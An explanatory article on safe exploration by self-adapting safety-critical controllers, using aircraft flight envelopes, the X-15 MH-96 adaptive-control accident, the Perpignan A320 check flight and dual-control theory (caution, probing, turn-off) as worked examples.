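# Caution in exploration by self-adapting safety-critical systems

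## Why would a safety-critical system need to explore?

In machine learning, exploration means taking an action at least partly for the information it will yield. A chess program explores when it tries an unfamiliar opening, and at worst it loses the game. When a program flies an aircraft or runs a chemical plant, a single bad trial can kill people. Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades, as have researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They have not solved it, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still describe safe exploration as a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world.

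### Terms, and an aircraft to attach them to

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) uses two definitions from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: an accident is an unplanned event that results in a loss, and a hazard is a system state that will lead to an accident under worst-case environmental conditions. A system that explores can enter a hazardous state and come out unharmed only because, for example, the air happened to be calm, so the absence of an accident is weak evidence that the trial was safe.

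A self-adapting system changes its own behaviour during operation in response to what it observes. Diemert and Weber follow the computer scientist Danny Weyns in dividing such a system into two parts. One part does the job, and a second part monitors the first and changes its settings. On their account only the first part is safety-critical in the strict sense, since it alone acts on the world, although the second can contribute to a hazard by choosing bad settings. (They go on to sort adaptations into four types by their effect on the argument that the system is safe.)

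Suppose an airliner suffers damage its designers did not foresee, and its flight controller can relearn how the aircraft responds. The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the aircraft at one moment. Norouzi, Kosari and Sabour (2019), in *Evaluating the Effects of Control Surfaces Failure on the GTM*, use eight: airspeed, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the angle of sideslip, three rates of rotation, and the bank and pitch angles. An *action* is a setting of the controls. In their work, the controls are the throttle, the elevator (which pitches the nose up or down), the ailerons (which roll the aircraft) and the rudder (which swings the nose left or right). A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. A *model* predicts the next state from the present state and the action.

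Damage makes the old model wrong. The old policy, which the designers tuned to that model, may then be wrong too.

Many machines can handle uncertainty simply by avoiding it. Diemert and Weber give the example of a parcel robot whose operator sends it out only in fair weather, on streets with familiar pavements. A damaged aircraft cannot avoid uncertainty because it has to land. To do so, it must slow down, turn and change the shape of its wings, all of which take it away from the condition in which it has just been flying successfully.

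### The flight envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, angles and loads at which a pilot or controller can fly it safely.

The low-speed edge is the stall. A wing that flies more slowly must meet the air at a steeper angle to produce the same lift, and past a critical angle the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops. The speed at which this happens depends on how hard the wing is working. Engineers measure that by the load factor *n*, the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a textbook chapter, gives the stall speed as

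V_stall = √( 2nW / (ρ S C_Lmax) )

where W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C_Lmax the largest lift coefficient the wing can reach. Stall speed therefore rises with the square root of the load factor. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees the load factor is 2, so an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in straight flight will stall at about 170 knots in the turn.

The other edge is structural. Designers of large airliners usually work to a limit of 2.5 times the aircraft's weight for upward manoeuvring loads, and they must make the structure strong enough to carry 1.5 times that limit. The aircraft also has a never-exceed speed, beyond which the airframe may be damaged or begin to shake itself apart. The two edges meet at a corner, which is at about 190 knots for the example aircraft that stalls at 120 knots (120 times the square root of 2.5). If the pilot pulls hard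 below that speed, the wing stalls before the load reaches the limit, but above it the load reaches the limit first.

Engineers draw these as sharp lines on a diagram, but strictly speaking the diagram is valid for only one weight, and nearly everything else in the formula can also change in flight.

Ice is the most common example. According to the FAA's *Pilot Guide* (2015), an icing handbook from the US aviation regulator, ice often cuts the maximum lift coefficient by 30%, and large horn-shaped accretions can cut it by 40% to 50%. By the formula, a 30% cut raises the 120-knot stall speed to about 143 knots, and a 50% cut raises it to 170. In cruise, where the angle of attack is small, the same ice may hardly affect lift at all, so the pilot reaches the new limit only when slowing down to land. The aircraft's configuration can also shift the limit. With ice on the tailplane, lowering the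 flaps may stall the tail and pitch the nose down, even though it is a standard precaution that normally moves the wing further from its own stall.

Damage can give an aircraft faults that depend on how it is flown. On 4 October 1992 El Al flight 1862, a Boeing 747 freighter, lost both engines from its right wing as it climbed out of Amsterdam, along with part of that wing's leading edge. According to the Netherlands Aviation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report 92-11* (1994), the two wings produced essentially equal lift at small angles of attack. At larger angles the damaged wing gained less lift than the intact one, so raising the nose also rolled the aircraft to the right. At 270 knots and very high power it could just hold level flight. Its performance deteriorated below about 260 knots, and at 256 it descended at a considerable rate. In the last minute the nose came up, probably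 because the crew wanted to slow the descent. The aircraft lost speed, the crew added thrust on the two left engines, and the rolling force exceeded what the remaining controls could oppose. The FAA's later summary of the accident, *Boeing 747-200F*, lists four deaths on board and 43 on the ground.

The board wrote that the situation was "completely unknown" to the pilots, and the case shows that an edge can move within seconds to a place that appears in no manual. Better information might not have saved the flight, since the board also judged a safe landing to be close to impossible. Norouzi and colleagues cite Boeing's count of 14 airliner accidents and 1,129 deaths from loss of control between 2008 and 2017, more than from any other category. They add that pilots cannot train for every possible failure, so a pilot planning a safe landing may command a manoeuvre that the damaged aircraft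 can no longer perform.

### Learning before the flight, and learning during it

One response is to do all the learning beforehand. Engineers compute or train everything on the ground, freeze the result, and install it. Norouzi and colleagues analysed one such database, which contains 168 flight envelopes for a 5.5% scale model of an airliner, computed at four altitudes with the ailerons or the rudder jammed or restricted to various degrees. Other researchers have proposed carrying such a database on board and interpolating between its entries after a failure. Frozen learning has the large advantage that inspectors can examine exactly what will fly. Its weakness is coverage. Each of the 164 failure cases in the database involves one type of control surface, so interpolating between them will not produce an envelope for an aircraft with two engines gone and a torn wing.

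The alternative is to learn in flight. *Passive* learning uses whatever data ordinary operation happens to supply. The controller flies as it would have flown anyway, records what the aircraft does, and updates its model. *Active* exploration adds or alters actions in order to learn something. An engineer might, for instance, superimpose a small movement of the elevator on the normal commands and watch the response. Engineers call such an input a probing signal. (The wider problem of choosing inputs that steer a system and inform about it at the same time goes by the name of dual control.)

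Passive learning sounds like the obvious choice, since it adds no risk. The trouble is that normal flying leaves out a good deal. A made-up case shows why. Let α be the number of degrees by which the angle of attack has strayed from its steady value, and δ the elevator movement in degrees, counted positive when it pushes the nose up. Suppose the pitching acceleration is

acceleration = −a·α + b·δ

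where *a* measures how strongly the aircraft rights itself and *b* how strongly the elevator acts. The autopilot corrects every deviation by the same rule, δ = −2α. Put that rule into the equation and it becomes

acceleration = −(a + 2b)·α

The controller can learn only the sum a + 2b, however long it records. Suppose the intact aircraft had a = 2 and b = 4, a sum of 10, and that after the damage the sum is 4. The elevator could have lost three quarters of its power (a = 2, b = 1). Or the elevator could be undamaged and the aircraft unstable (a = −4, b = 4), in which case any pause in control will let the nose pitch uncontrollably. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but they require very different handling, especially in the last seconds before touchdown, when the pilot needs the elevator most. One extra degree of elevator, added only to see what happens, would distinguish them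 at once, because the acceleration would change by 1 in the first case and by 4 in the second.

Real aircraft data contain gusts and pilots' corrections, so the ambiguity is rarely this complete. But flight data still show how an aircraft responds only if something has disturbed it enough, as the NASA study *Simulation Evaluation of Pilot Inputs for Real Time Modeling* states. In that study, five airline pilots flew a representative task to test whether their ordinary inputs disturb the aircraft enough and whether it is practical for pilots to add more on cue. *Real-Time Dynamic Modeling*, by Morelli and Smith, treats the information content of the data as a design problem. Its techniques include optimising inputs to excite the aircraft, using prior knowledge, and deliberately forgetting old data. Forgetting is useful after damage, when the old data no longer describe the aircraft.

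Longer recording cannot fill a second gap, because passive data cover only the states and actions that the system has visited. The investigators of El Al 1862 had the flight recorder and months to study it, and they still warned that their analysis of the aircraft's performance could not be extrapolated to conditions other than those it had met on that flight. A controller on board would have had the same problem and much less time. Its data from 270 knots might have been excellent, but it would still have had to guess how the aircraft would behave at 240 knots. Active exploration fills this gap by trying a new action and observing its effect. A good physical model can sometimes replace the trial, but only to the extent that its assumptions still hold after the damage.

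### Why random trials will not do

Reinforcement learning has a simple standard recipe for exploration. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a version called epsilon-greedy, in which the program usually takes the action it currently rates best but, with a small probability, epsilon, takes a random one. Given enough time, the program tries everything. This works well in a video game, where a crash does no damage and the next attempt starts immediately, but a real aircraft that crashes is destroyed and can learn nothing more.

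Random exploration looks discouraging for an aircraft even at a low rate. If a controller issues 50 commands a second and 1% of them are random, it makes a random movement every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour. The chance of having none in the last ten seconds before touchdown is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Cutting the random share to 0.01% still leaves an average of 18 random movements an hour, and the controller then gathers information a hundred times more slowly.

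Most of that information would be poor anyway. A command that lasts a fiftieth of a second barely moves a heavy control surface before the next command cancels it. To learn how the aircraft behaves with the elevator two degrees further up, the controller has to hold the elevator there for perhaps a second, which takes about 50 consistent commands. Independent random choices will almost never produce such a run. A designer can make each random action last longer, but then it lasts long enough to do harm.

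The recipe also has a deeper fault, because it discovers danger through the reward. In *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) mark certain states as fatal, meaning that the system must avoid them whatever reward might follow. A learner without a model cannot predict these states and can penalize a crash only after it happens. Mannucci and colleagues, who tested their method on a simulated elevator-control task, therefore prefer learners that use a model to look ahead, but they acknowledge that avoiding fatal states then depends on how accurate the model is.

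That dependence creates a trade-off between safety and learning. If the model already predicts a trial's result accurately, the system can judge the trial's safety fairly reliably in advance but will learn almost nothing from it. The most informative trials are often those where the model is least accurate, and the prediction that they will be safe is no more accurate than the rest of the model. According to Mannucci and colleagues, when an aircraft's behaviour is known only to within some range, the range of possible futures widens with every step the controller looks ahead.

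The one-degree elevator test above is informative and, in the middle of the envelope at a safe height, probably harmless. But it may leave the important question unanswered because, as the FAA warns about ice, effects that do not show in the middle may appear at the edge. To find out whether a damaged aircraft can still fly at 240 knots, the controller has to slow it toward that speed, and the aircraft may turn out to be unable to fly there. Refusing the trial does not solve the problem, since a controller that would not go below 270 knots would have to land at 270 knots. Mannucci and colleagues call exploration "fearful" when it is so conservative that the controller never learns enough to do its task, even though a reasonably safe way of doing it exists.

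## How can gathering information cause an accident?

The most obvious way for information gathering to cause an accident is for a trial to cross a limit that nobody had located, for example if a controller slows the damaged aircraft to 240 knots and loses control. There are at least three other ways. The signal used to gather information can itself disturb the system. A trial can depend on the safeguard it is testing. A trial can also pass without incident but yield misleading data, so that the learner later acts on a wrong model. An accident can fit more than one of these descriptions, and the loss of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967 fits two.

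### Crossing an unlocated limit

Stanford's autonomous helicopter first crashed while a human pilot was exploring the boundaries of its flight envelope (Abbeel and Ng, 2005, *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*). The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, which put too much strain on the rotor head, the assembly that holds the blades, and it disintegrated in mid-air. The account is a single footnote that gives no loads or speeds, so it does not show how far past the limit the helicopter went. The crash does show how easily a pilot can miss such a limit, since the stops on a control stick mark how far the stick can travel, not how much load the rotor head can bear.

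A human pilot made those movements, but some learning programs would produce similar ones. Abbeel and Ng wrote their paper partly to argue against an algorithm called E3, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. E3 steers a system toward the states that its model predicts poorly, until the model is accurate for every state the system can reach. On a helicopter, those states include crashes. Abbeel and Ng add that in a chemical plant the same strategy could well cause an explosion. Their own policies, by contrast, start from a human demonstration and are always meant to fly as well as possible. They write that none of many dozens of these policies had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot did.

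A run of harmless trials can make the next one look safer than it is. Suppose a damaged aircraft flies well at 260 knots and cannot fly at 200, and its minimum speed is equally likely to be anywhere in between. The controller slows down in steps of 10 knots. The chance that the step to 250 takes the aircraft below its minimum speed is 1 in 6. If the aircraft still flies at 250, its minimum speed must be between 200 and 250, so the chance is 1 in 5 for the step to 240, then 1 in 4, 1 in 3 and 1 in 2 for the next three steps. Each success raises the risk of the next step because it rules out some of the higher values the minimum speed could have had.

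Smaller steps reduce how far the aircraft overshoots the limit, but they do not change the total chance of crossing it on the way to a given speed. Reducing the overshoot helps a lot if the overshoot is reversible. A pilot at a safe height can usually recover from a gentle stall but cannot recover from a broken rotor head.

### A controller that measured by oscillating

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and on its highest flights it climbed above nearly all of the atmosphere before falling back in. This made it very hard to control, because a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply in thick air but does nothing in near-vacuum. The designer has to choose the right *gain*, which here is the number of degrees the tail moves for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation. A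 gain that suits thin air is far too strong in the thicker air lower down.

Most supersonic aircraft of the time adjusted their gains from air measurements, using a schedule that engineers had worked out beforehand. In *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar*, Gregory objected that such a schedule needs detailed aerodynamic data for the whole flight, as well as air measurements that a vehicle at the edge of space cannot get. One of the three X-15s therefore carried the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96, a self-adapting controller that set its gain without air measurements.

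It relied instead on a general property of feedback. A control loop that reacts with some delay starts to oscillate by itself if it reacts too strongly. In simplified form, call the controller's gain K and the effectiveness of the tail L. Oscillation begins when the product K × L reaches some fixed value c, so the critical gain is

K_crit = c / L

A controller that finds the gain at which oscillation starts has therefore, in effect, measured L.

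Gregory describes how the machinery did this. When nothing is oscillating, a constant bias slowly raises the gain. A filter and a compensating network ensure that the first part to become unstable is the hydraulic servo, the device that drives the tail surfaces. At the critical gain the servo enters a *limit cycle*, a small oscillation that neither dies away nor grows. Another filter picks out the frequency of that oscillation, and a circuit converts the result into an amplitude. The gain changer then compares the amplitude with a fixed reference. If the oscillation is too large it lowers the gain, and if the oscillation is too small it raises the gain again. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), write this comparison as

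y = |filtered controller output| − k_set

where k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation and y is the signal that drives the gain.

This is an unusual form of exploration because the controller adds no separate test input. Instead, it raises its own gain until the loop starts to oscillate, which shows that the gain has reached its critical value. Engineers normally keep the gain well below this value as a safety margin. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (Thompson and Welsh, 1970) explains that the MH-96's designers wanted almost no margin, because that gave the highest possible gain at every moment.

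The oscillation was harmless in itself. When the Air Force tried a similar system on an F-101 fighter, the servo oscillated four times a second with about the same amplitude as the background noise, and according to Gregory the pilots could not detect it. Problems arose when the oscillation no longer measured the critical gain well, which could happen in two opposite ways.

Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all produced some signal at the frequency that the filter let through. The gain changer responded to these as it would to a limit cycle, and cut the gain below the critical value. A large command could have the opposite effect by saturating the electronics and masking the small oscillation. The gain then kept rising past the critical value until the servo loop became unstable. Slack in the mechanical linkage also hid small oscillations while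 the gain drifted upward. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that saturation briefly left the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights, and that on one of them it began with a rather modest command from the pilot.

Another weakness was that the oscillation tested the loop only for small movements. The actuators that moved the tail could travel at most 26 degrees per second. They could cover one degree in about 0.04 seconds but needed 0.77 seconds for 20 degrees, so the delay was much longer for a large command than for a small one. Delay makes a feedback loop unstable, so a gain that was just acceptable for the small oscillation could be too high for large tail movements.

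Despite this, the MH-96 had a good record. It flew 65 times between December 1961 and November 1967, reached 354,200 feet, and had only two persistent failures, one of which the pilot noticed. Its gain was off the critical value most of the time, but pilots usually couldn't feel any effect. It kept working after changes to the aircraft, including a half-inch coat of experimental material on one side of the tail. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry, where it damped out oscillations before the air loads built up. Elsewhere they rated the two about equally. Thompson and Welsh concluded that the fixed-gain system had handled satisfactorily beyond six times the speed of sound, and they doubted that most aircraft needed an adaptive one.

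### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams, the pilot, died on the 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline of less than five minutes from launch to break-up.

Adams left the B-52 at 10:30:07 on a flight planned to reach 250,000 feet. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft. The experiment, a probe for measuring the shock wave in front of the wing, had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* (NASA, 2015), which reviews the accident, says that the designers had bought the motor off the shelf and did not know that it contained a high-voltage part.

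The noise lasted until 10:33:53, and the gain changer responded by cutting the gain. In the atmosphere this would have mattered little, since even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling. Outside the atmosphere, the X-15 steered with small rocket jets, and the MH-96 used its gain as a measure of whether the air was thin enough to need them. It armed the jets when the average gain rose to 90% of the maximum and disarmed them when it fell to 60%. Because the noise kept the gain low, the jets were off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere, and the cockpit had no indicator to show this.

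Adams reported malfunction lights at 10:31:28. He then began a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre but banked further than planned, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which he re-engaged within about five seconds. The ground controller kept telling him he looked good. At 10:33:05 he took direct control of a separate set of jets with his left hand. He apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and he turned the nose further away from the direction of flight. By the time he had descended to 240,000 feet, the aircraft was travelling sideways, and it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

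About ten seconds into the spin, a circuit for detecting failed sensors switched off the yaw damper. The circuit was set to treat any yaw rate above 20 degrees per second as a sign of a broken gyroscope, but the gyroscope was measuring the yaw rate correctly.

The X-15 came out of the spin at 10:34:30, upside down in a 45-degree dive at about 120,000 feet. By then the gain was too high instead of too low. During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation had masked the small oscillation, and all the gains had climbed to their maximum. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, the tail grew more effective, so the critical gain dropped while the actual gain stayed at its maximum. If the tail's effectiveness L rises tenfold, the gain K has to fall to a tenth of its value to keep the loop stable.

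At 10:34:37 the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees and back about every second and a half, which was as fast as they could move. The same surfaces also controlled roll, so Adams lost control of both pitch and roll. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up. Dydek and colleagues list loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways in their reconstruction.

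### How much of it was the adaptive controller's doing?

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Its cause therefore matters well beyond the X-15, and engineers have disagreed about it for decades. A caption on Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributed the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Thompson and Welsh thought that separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster actuators, would have prevented the final oscillation, but they also wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have worked despite those design compromises.

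Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce the accident by simulating the X-15 and the MH-96. They modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun, and its adaptive gain entered a limit cycle. They concluded that the failure had changed the aircraft's behaviour too much for the MH-96 to adapt to. A modern adaptive controller they designed recovered from the same simulated failure.

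Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to managers who did not require tests of the experiment at high altitude, and to an aircraft design and a ground team that both failed to alert Adams to the problem. They say the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. They list the MH-96 only among the contributing factors, because it was known to oscillate near maximum gain and its design let its faults interfere with the pilot's control. But they also hold that the oscillation it induced produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise treats the electrical, instrument and control failures as parts of one chain.

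The second account rests on better evidence. Dydek and colleagues state that no recorded data from the crash were available and that they worked from radio transcripts, but Thompson and Welsh had already published a time history of the flight that included the gain and the servo position. That record shows a noisy gain signal and disarmed jets, which is a different fault from the simulated one, in which a tail surface lost most of its power. The simulated aircraft also never came out of its spin, whereas the real one did and then broke up. An automatic controller stood in for the pilot, so the simulation could not include a misread display. The simulation shows that one serious failure could defeat the MH-96, but not that this failure occurred. A later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), describes more cautiously how the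 controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

On either account the MH-96 did not start the trouble, but its method of measurement made it worse twice. First, noise pushed the gain down and disarmed the jets. Later, the spin hid the oscillation and left the gain too high. The second error was deadlier because the method required the controller to work at the edge of instability, with almost no margin for a bad measurement.

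Engineers could probably have foreseen the final oscillation. According to NASA's 2015 review, its mechanism was discovered through describing-function analysis, an old pencil-and-paper method for predicting when a nonlinear control loop will sustain an oscillation. Jeb Orr, who worked on the analysis, said that designers who rely on simulation alone might have missed it. Engineers had treated the limit cycle as benign because it was harmless within its own subsystem.

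### Relying on the safeguard under test

The direct way to find out whether a protective system works is to create the danger and see whether the system responds. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France during a check of this kind. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the lease required a check flight. All seven people on board died, according to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary from the French accident investigators. People chose the test and flew it, and no learning system had any part in the decision.

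The A320's computers normally prevent a stall. As the aircraft slows and its angle of attack rises, they stop the automatic trim, then apply full thrust, and finally hold the angle below the stalling value even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. To test this protection, the pilot slows the aircraft by about one knot per second and pulls the stick back to its stop. This is quite safe if the protection works, but if it doesn't, the test itself will stall the aircraft.

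The manufacturer's manual required crews to make the check in clear conditions and no lower than about 10,000 feet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report. Crews also had to review the minimum speeds beforehand, anticipate that the protection might fail, and decide how they would stop the test. FlightGlobal's report on the investigators' preliminary findings gives the relevant speed for this aircraft as 123 knots, and a crew that stopped the test at that speed would not have needed the protection.

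Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft with water and probably had not properly masked the sensors that measure the angle of attack. Water got into at least two of the three sensors and froze when the aircraft climbed to 32,000 feet. The vanes on these sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, normal values for cruising flight. The computers could not detect an approaching stall from these readings, and the pilots did not know that anything was wrong.

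The test then went ahead without several of the manual's precautions. An air traffic controller refused to let the crew manoeuvre in general airspace, so they had to improvise the rest of their programme. The captain first proposed postponing or dropping the low-speed check, but he later began it in clear air on the approach to Perpignan, as the aircraft descended through 4,080 feet. The crew had not reviewed the height and speed limits. When the captain asked for speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot told him to slow down until the protection activated, which left the safeguard's successful activation as the only signal for ending the test.

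The captain pulled the stick fully back and nothing intervened. The one working sensor set off a stall warning at 99 knots, 24 knots below the figure FlightGlobal gives. By then the automatic trim had moved the tailplane to its full nose-up position, and when the captain applied full thrust, the nose rose further than he could counter with the stick. The computers treated conflicting speed data as a failure and switched to a more basic mode, in which the pilot has to trim by hand, but the captain did not. The recording ends 62 seconds after the first warning.

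The investigators also cited a lack of training for check flights, poor coordination among three pilots who had not worked together, and possible fatigue. An accident with so many causes does not prove that testing a safeguard is inherently reckless. But unlike the crew's improvised test, the extra height and the minimum speed did not depend on the angle-of-attack sensors. A self-adapting system that tested its own protection by deliberately triggering it would need a similar stopping rule, based on data from a source the protection does not use.

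### Data that mislead the learner

A trial can also cause harm later. The system survives the trial and fits a model to the result, but the model is wrong. The controller then computes its actions from that model as it would from a correct one.

Ordinary flight data can even make a control appear to work backwards. Take a made-up aircraft whose pitching acceleration is

acceleration = b·δ + g

where δ is the elevator movement in degrees, positive for nose-up, g is the effect of gusts, and the true value of b is 1. The autopilot immediately cancels half of every gust, so δ = −g/2. The acceleration that remains is g/2. Whenever the elevator moves one degree nose-down, the record therefore shows the nose accelerating *upward* by 1. A learner that leaves gusts out of its model will conclude that b is −1.

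More of the same data only makes the wrong estimate look more certain, since every gust produces the same error. With the sign wrong, a controller trying to stop an upward acceleration of 1 will add one degree of nose-up elevator and raise the acceleration to 2. Inverted models also occurred in flight trials with a Cessna Citation. A probing signal unrelated to the gusts would reveal the true sign.

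A model does not have to be this badly wrong to be dangerous. Abbeel and Ng use a result called the Simulation Lemma, which limits how far a model's forecast for a given policy can be from the truth:

error in total reward ≤ H²·ε·R + η·H·R

Here H is the number of steps, R is the largest reward available at one step, ε is the largest error in the model's probabilities within the region it covers well, and η is the chance that the policy leaves that region at some point.

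The H² term weakens the lemma's guarantee as the forecast gets longer. Suppose a controller issues 50 commands a second, never leaves the well-modelled region, and has a model with an ε of 0.001. Over one second the forecast can be wrong by at most 5% of the largest possible total. Over ten seconds it can be wrong by 50%, and over twenty seconds by 100%, at which point the lemma guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel, but a model that predicts each next step very well can still predict the next half minute poorly.

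Planning tends to make such errors worse. A controller that uses its model to compare thousands of possible manoeuvres and picks the one with the best forecast will favour manoeuvres whose forecasts are too optimistic. Part of Abbeel and Ng's proof relies on a related observation, that if the policy that looks best in the model does clearly worse in practice than a human demonstration that the model evaluates correctly, the policy must be visiting states where the model is inaccurate. Their algorithm then adds the flight to its data and tries again, which is possible only if the helicopter survived.

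## What goes wrong when a system explores too little?

A controller that never ran an informative trial would avoid most of the accidents described so far, but it would also keep acting on its initial model even after damage or wear had made that model wrong. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum formulated this conflict as the problem of *dual control*, and engineers still study it in that form. Every action steers the system and also produces a response from which the controller can learn how the system behaves, but the action that steers best is seldom the most informative one.

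Feldbaum proposed that a good action combines caution with probing, as Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) explain in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*. *Caution* means acting more gently because the model is uncertain, and *probing* means acting more strongly than the immediate task requires so that the response reduces that uncertainty. Too much probing makes control worse, but a system that is too cautious does not improve its model.

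### A worked example

Suppose a controller has to hold some quantity at zero. Call its present error y and the controller's action u. The next error is

next y = y + b·u + noise

where b says how strongly the action works, and in which direction. On a damaged aircraft, b might be the remaining power of the elevator. The controller does not know b. It has an estimate m, and a variance P that measures how uncertain the estimate is.

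Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, uses this system to show that a controller has to learn under some kinds of uncertainty. A fixed rule u = −k·y multiplies the error by 1 − k·b at every step. If k is positive and b is negative, the multiplier is larger than 1 and the error grows. The same happens if k is negative and b is positive. So if the sign of b is unknown, no fixed k works.

A controller that trusts its estimate acts as if b were equal to m. It picks the action that would cancel the error exactly, u = −y/m. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, and many adaptive controllers work this way. A cautious controller instead minimises the expected square of the next error, which is

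(y + m·u)² + P·u² + noise variance

The middle term is the penalty for acting when b is poorly known, and it grows with the square of the action. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cautious rule, u = −m·y/(m² + P).

The action also determines how much the controller learns. With a noise variance of 1, the update formula that Klenske and Hennig (2015) give in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* becomes

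new P = P / (1 + P·u²)

A strong action makes b's effect stand out from the noise, and an action of zero leaves P where it was. Here are both rules for y = 1 and P = 1, with two different estimates of b:

| Estimate m | Rule | Action u | Expected squared next error | P afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | trusting | −2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | cautious | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | trusting | −10 | 101 | 0.01 |
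| 0.1 | cautious | −0.1 | 1.99 | 0.99 |

Doing nothing would give an expected squared error of 2. With m = 0.5, the trusting controller does much worse than that, but it removes four fifths of its uncertainty in one step. The cautious controller does slightly better than doing nothing but learns little.

### Turn-off

With m = 0.1, the trusting controller is dangerous, but the cautious one learns too little. It barely acts, so P barely falls, and at the next step it faces the same choice with almost the same uncertainty. Control engineers call this *turn-off*. Klenske and Hennig trace it to work by Aoki in 1967 and Bar-Shalom in 1981, and Wittenmark had already written a report on it in 1971, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

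The cautious rule is the best one for a controller that has only one step left. When more steps remain, it goes wrong because it includes the immediate downside of a strong action but not the value of what the controller would learn from it.

Turn-off eventually ends in this example, but not in a way that suits a safety-critical system. While the controller is idle, noise keeps changing the error, and the cautious action grows in proportion to the error. When y reaches 10, the action is about −1, which is enough to halve P in one step. The controller starts to learn because it has lost control, which is too late if an error of 5 is enough to stall the aircraft. With a larger P, the error has to grow even more before the controller starts to learn.

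Turn-off is worse when b changes over time, because the controller then has to raise P at every step to allow for the change. Smaller actions yield less information, and the growing uncertainty makes the next action smaller still. The Technical University of Denmark's lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (DTU Compute, 2025) therefore recommend cautious controllers for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and call them unsuitable for time-varying systems in general, which include many of the systems that most need to adapt.

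### Why nobody computes the best action

In principle, the best action balances the immediate loss against how the controller could later use the information it gains. Engineers can define this action exactly by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step, but this is difficult because the controller's knowledge becomes part of the state. In the example, the best action depends on y, m and P together, and Åström calls such a combination the hyperstate.

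Three numbers are manageable, but the count rises quickly. For an aircraft with the eight state variables from the first section and 20 uncertain aerodynamic coefficients, even a simple bell-curve description of the coefficients adds 20 means and 210 variances and covariances, for a total of 238 numbers. A table with ten values for each number would have 10^238 entries. According to Åström, the equation can be solved numerically only in very simple cases. Klenske and Hennig show that even with one state, one unknown and two steps, the expected cost has no closed formula, and they had to estimate it by sampling.

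Designers therefore use approximations, many of which Wittenmark (1995) reviews in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*. Some add a test signal to a cautious controller, and others add a reward for information to the loss function.

Åström approximated the optimal rule for the one-variable example. When the error is large, the rule acts much like the cautious rule, presumably because an action big enough to correct a large error is informative anyway. When the error is moderate and the estimate is poor, it acts more strongly than the cautious rule does. In his simulation, b varied tenfold in size and changed sign halfway through, but the controller had little trouble and began probing well before the sign changed.

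### What is probing worth?

The worked example is small enough to calculate for two steps, averaging over the possible values of b and of the noise. With m = 0.5, the best first action is about −0.7 instead of the cautious −0.4, and it reduces the total expected squared error from 4.38 to 4.28, or by 2%. With m = 0.1, the best first action is about −0.5, five times the cautious one, and it reduces the total by 3%. The trusting controller's first action of −2 gives a total of 6.96 for m = 0.5, even if the controller then uses its better estimate perfectly. Compared with the cautious action, its expected squared error is 3.2 higher on the first step and only about 0.6 lower on the second.

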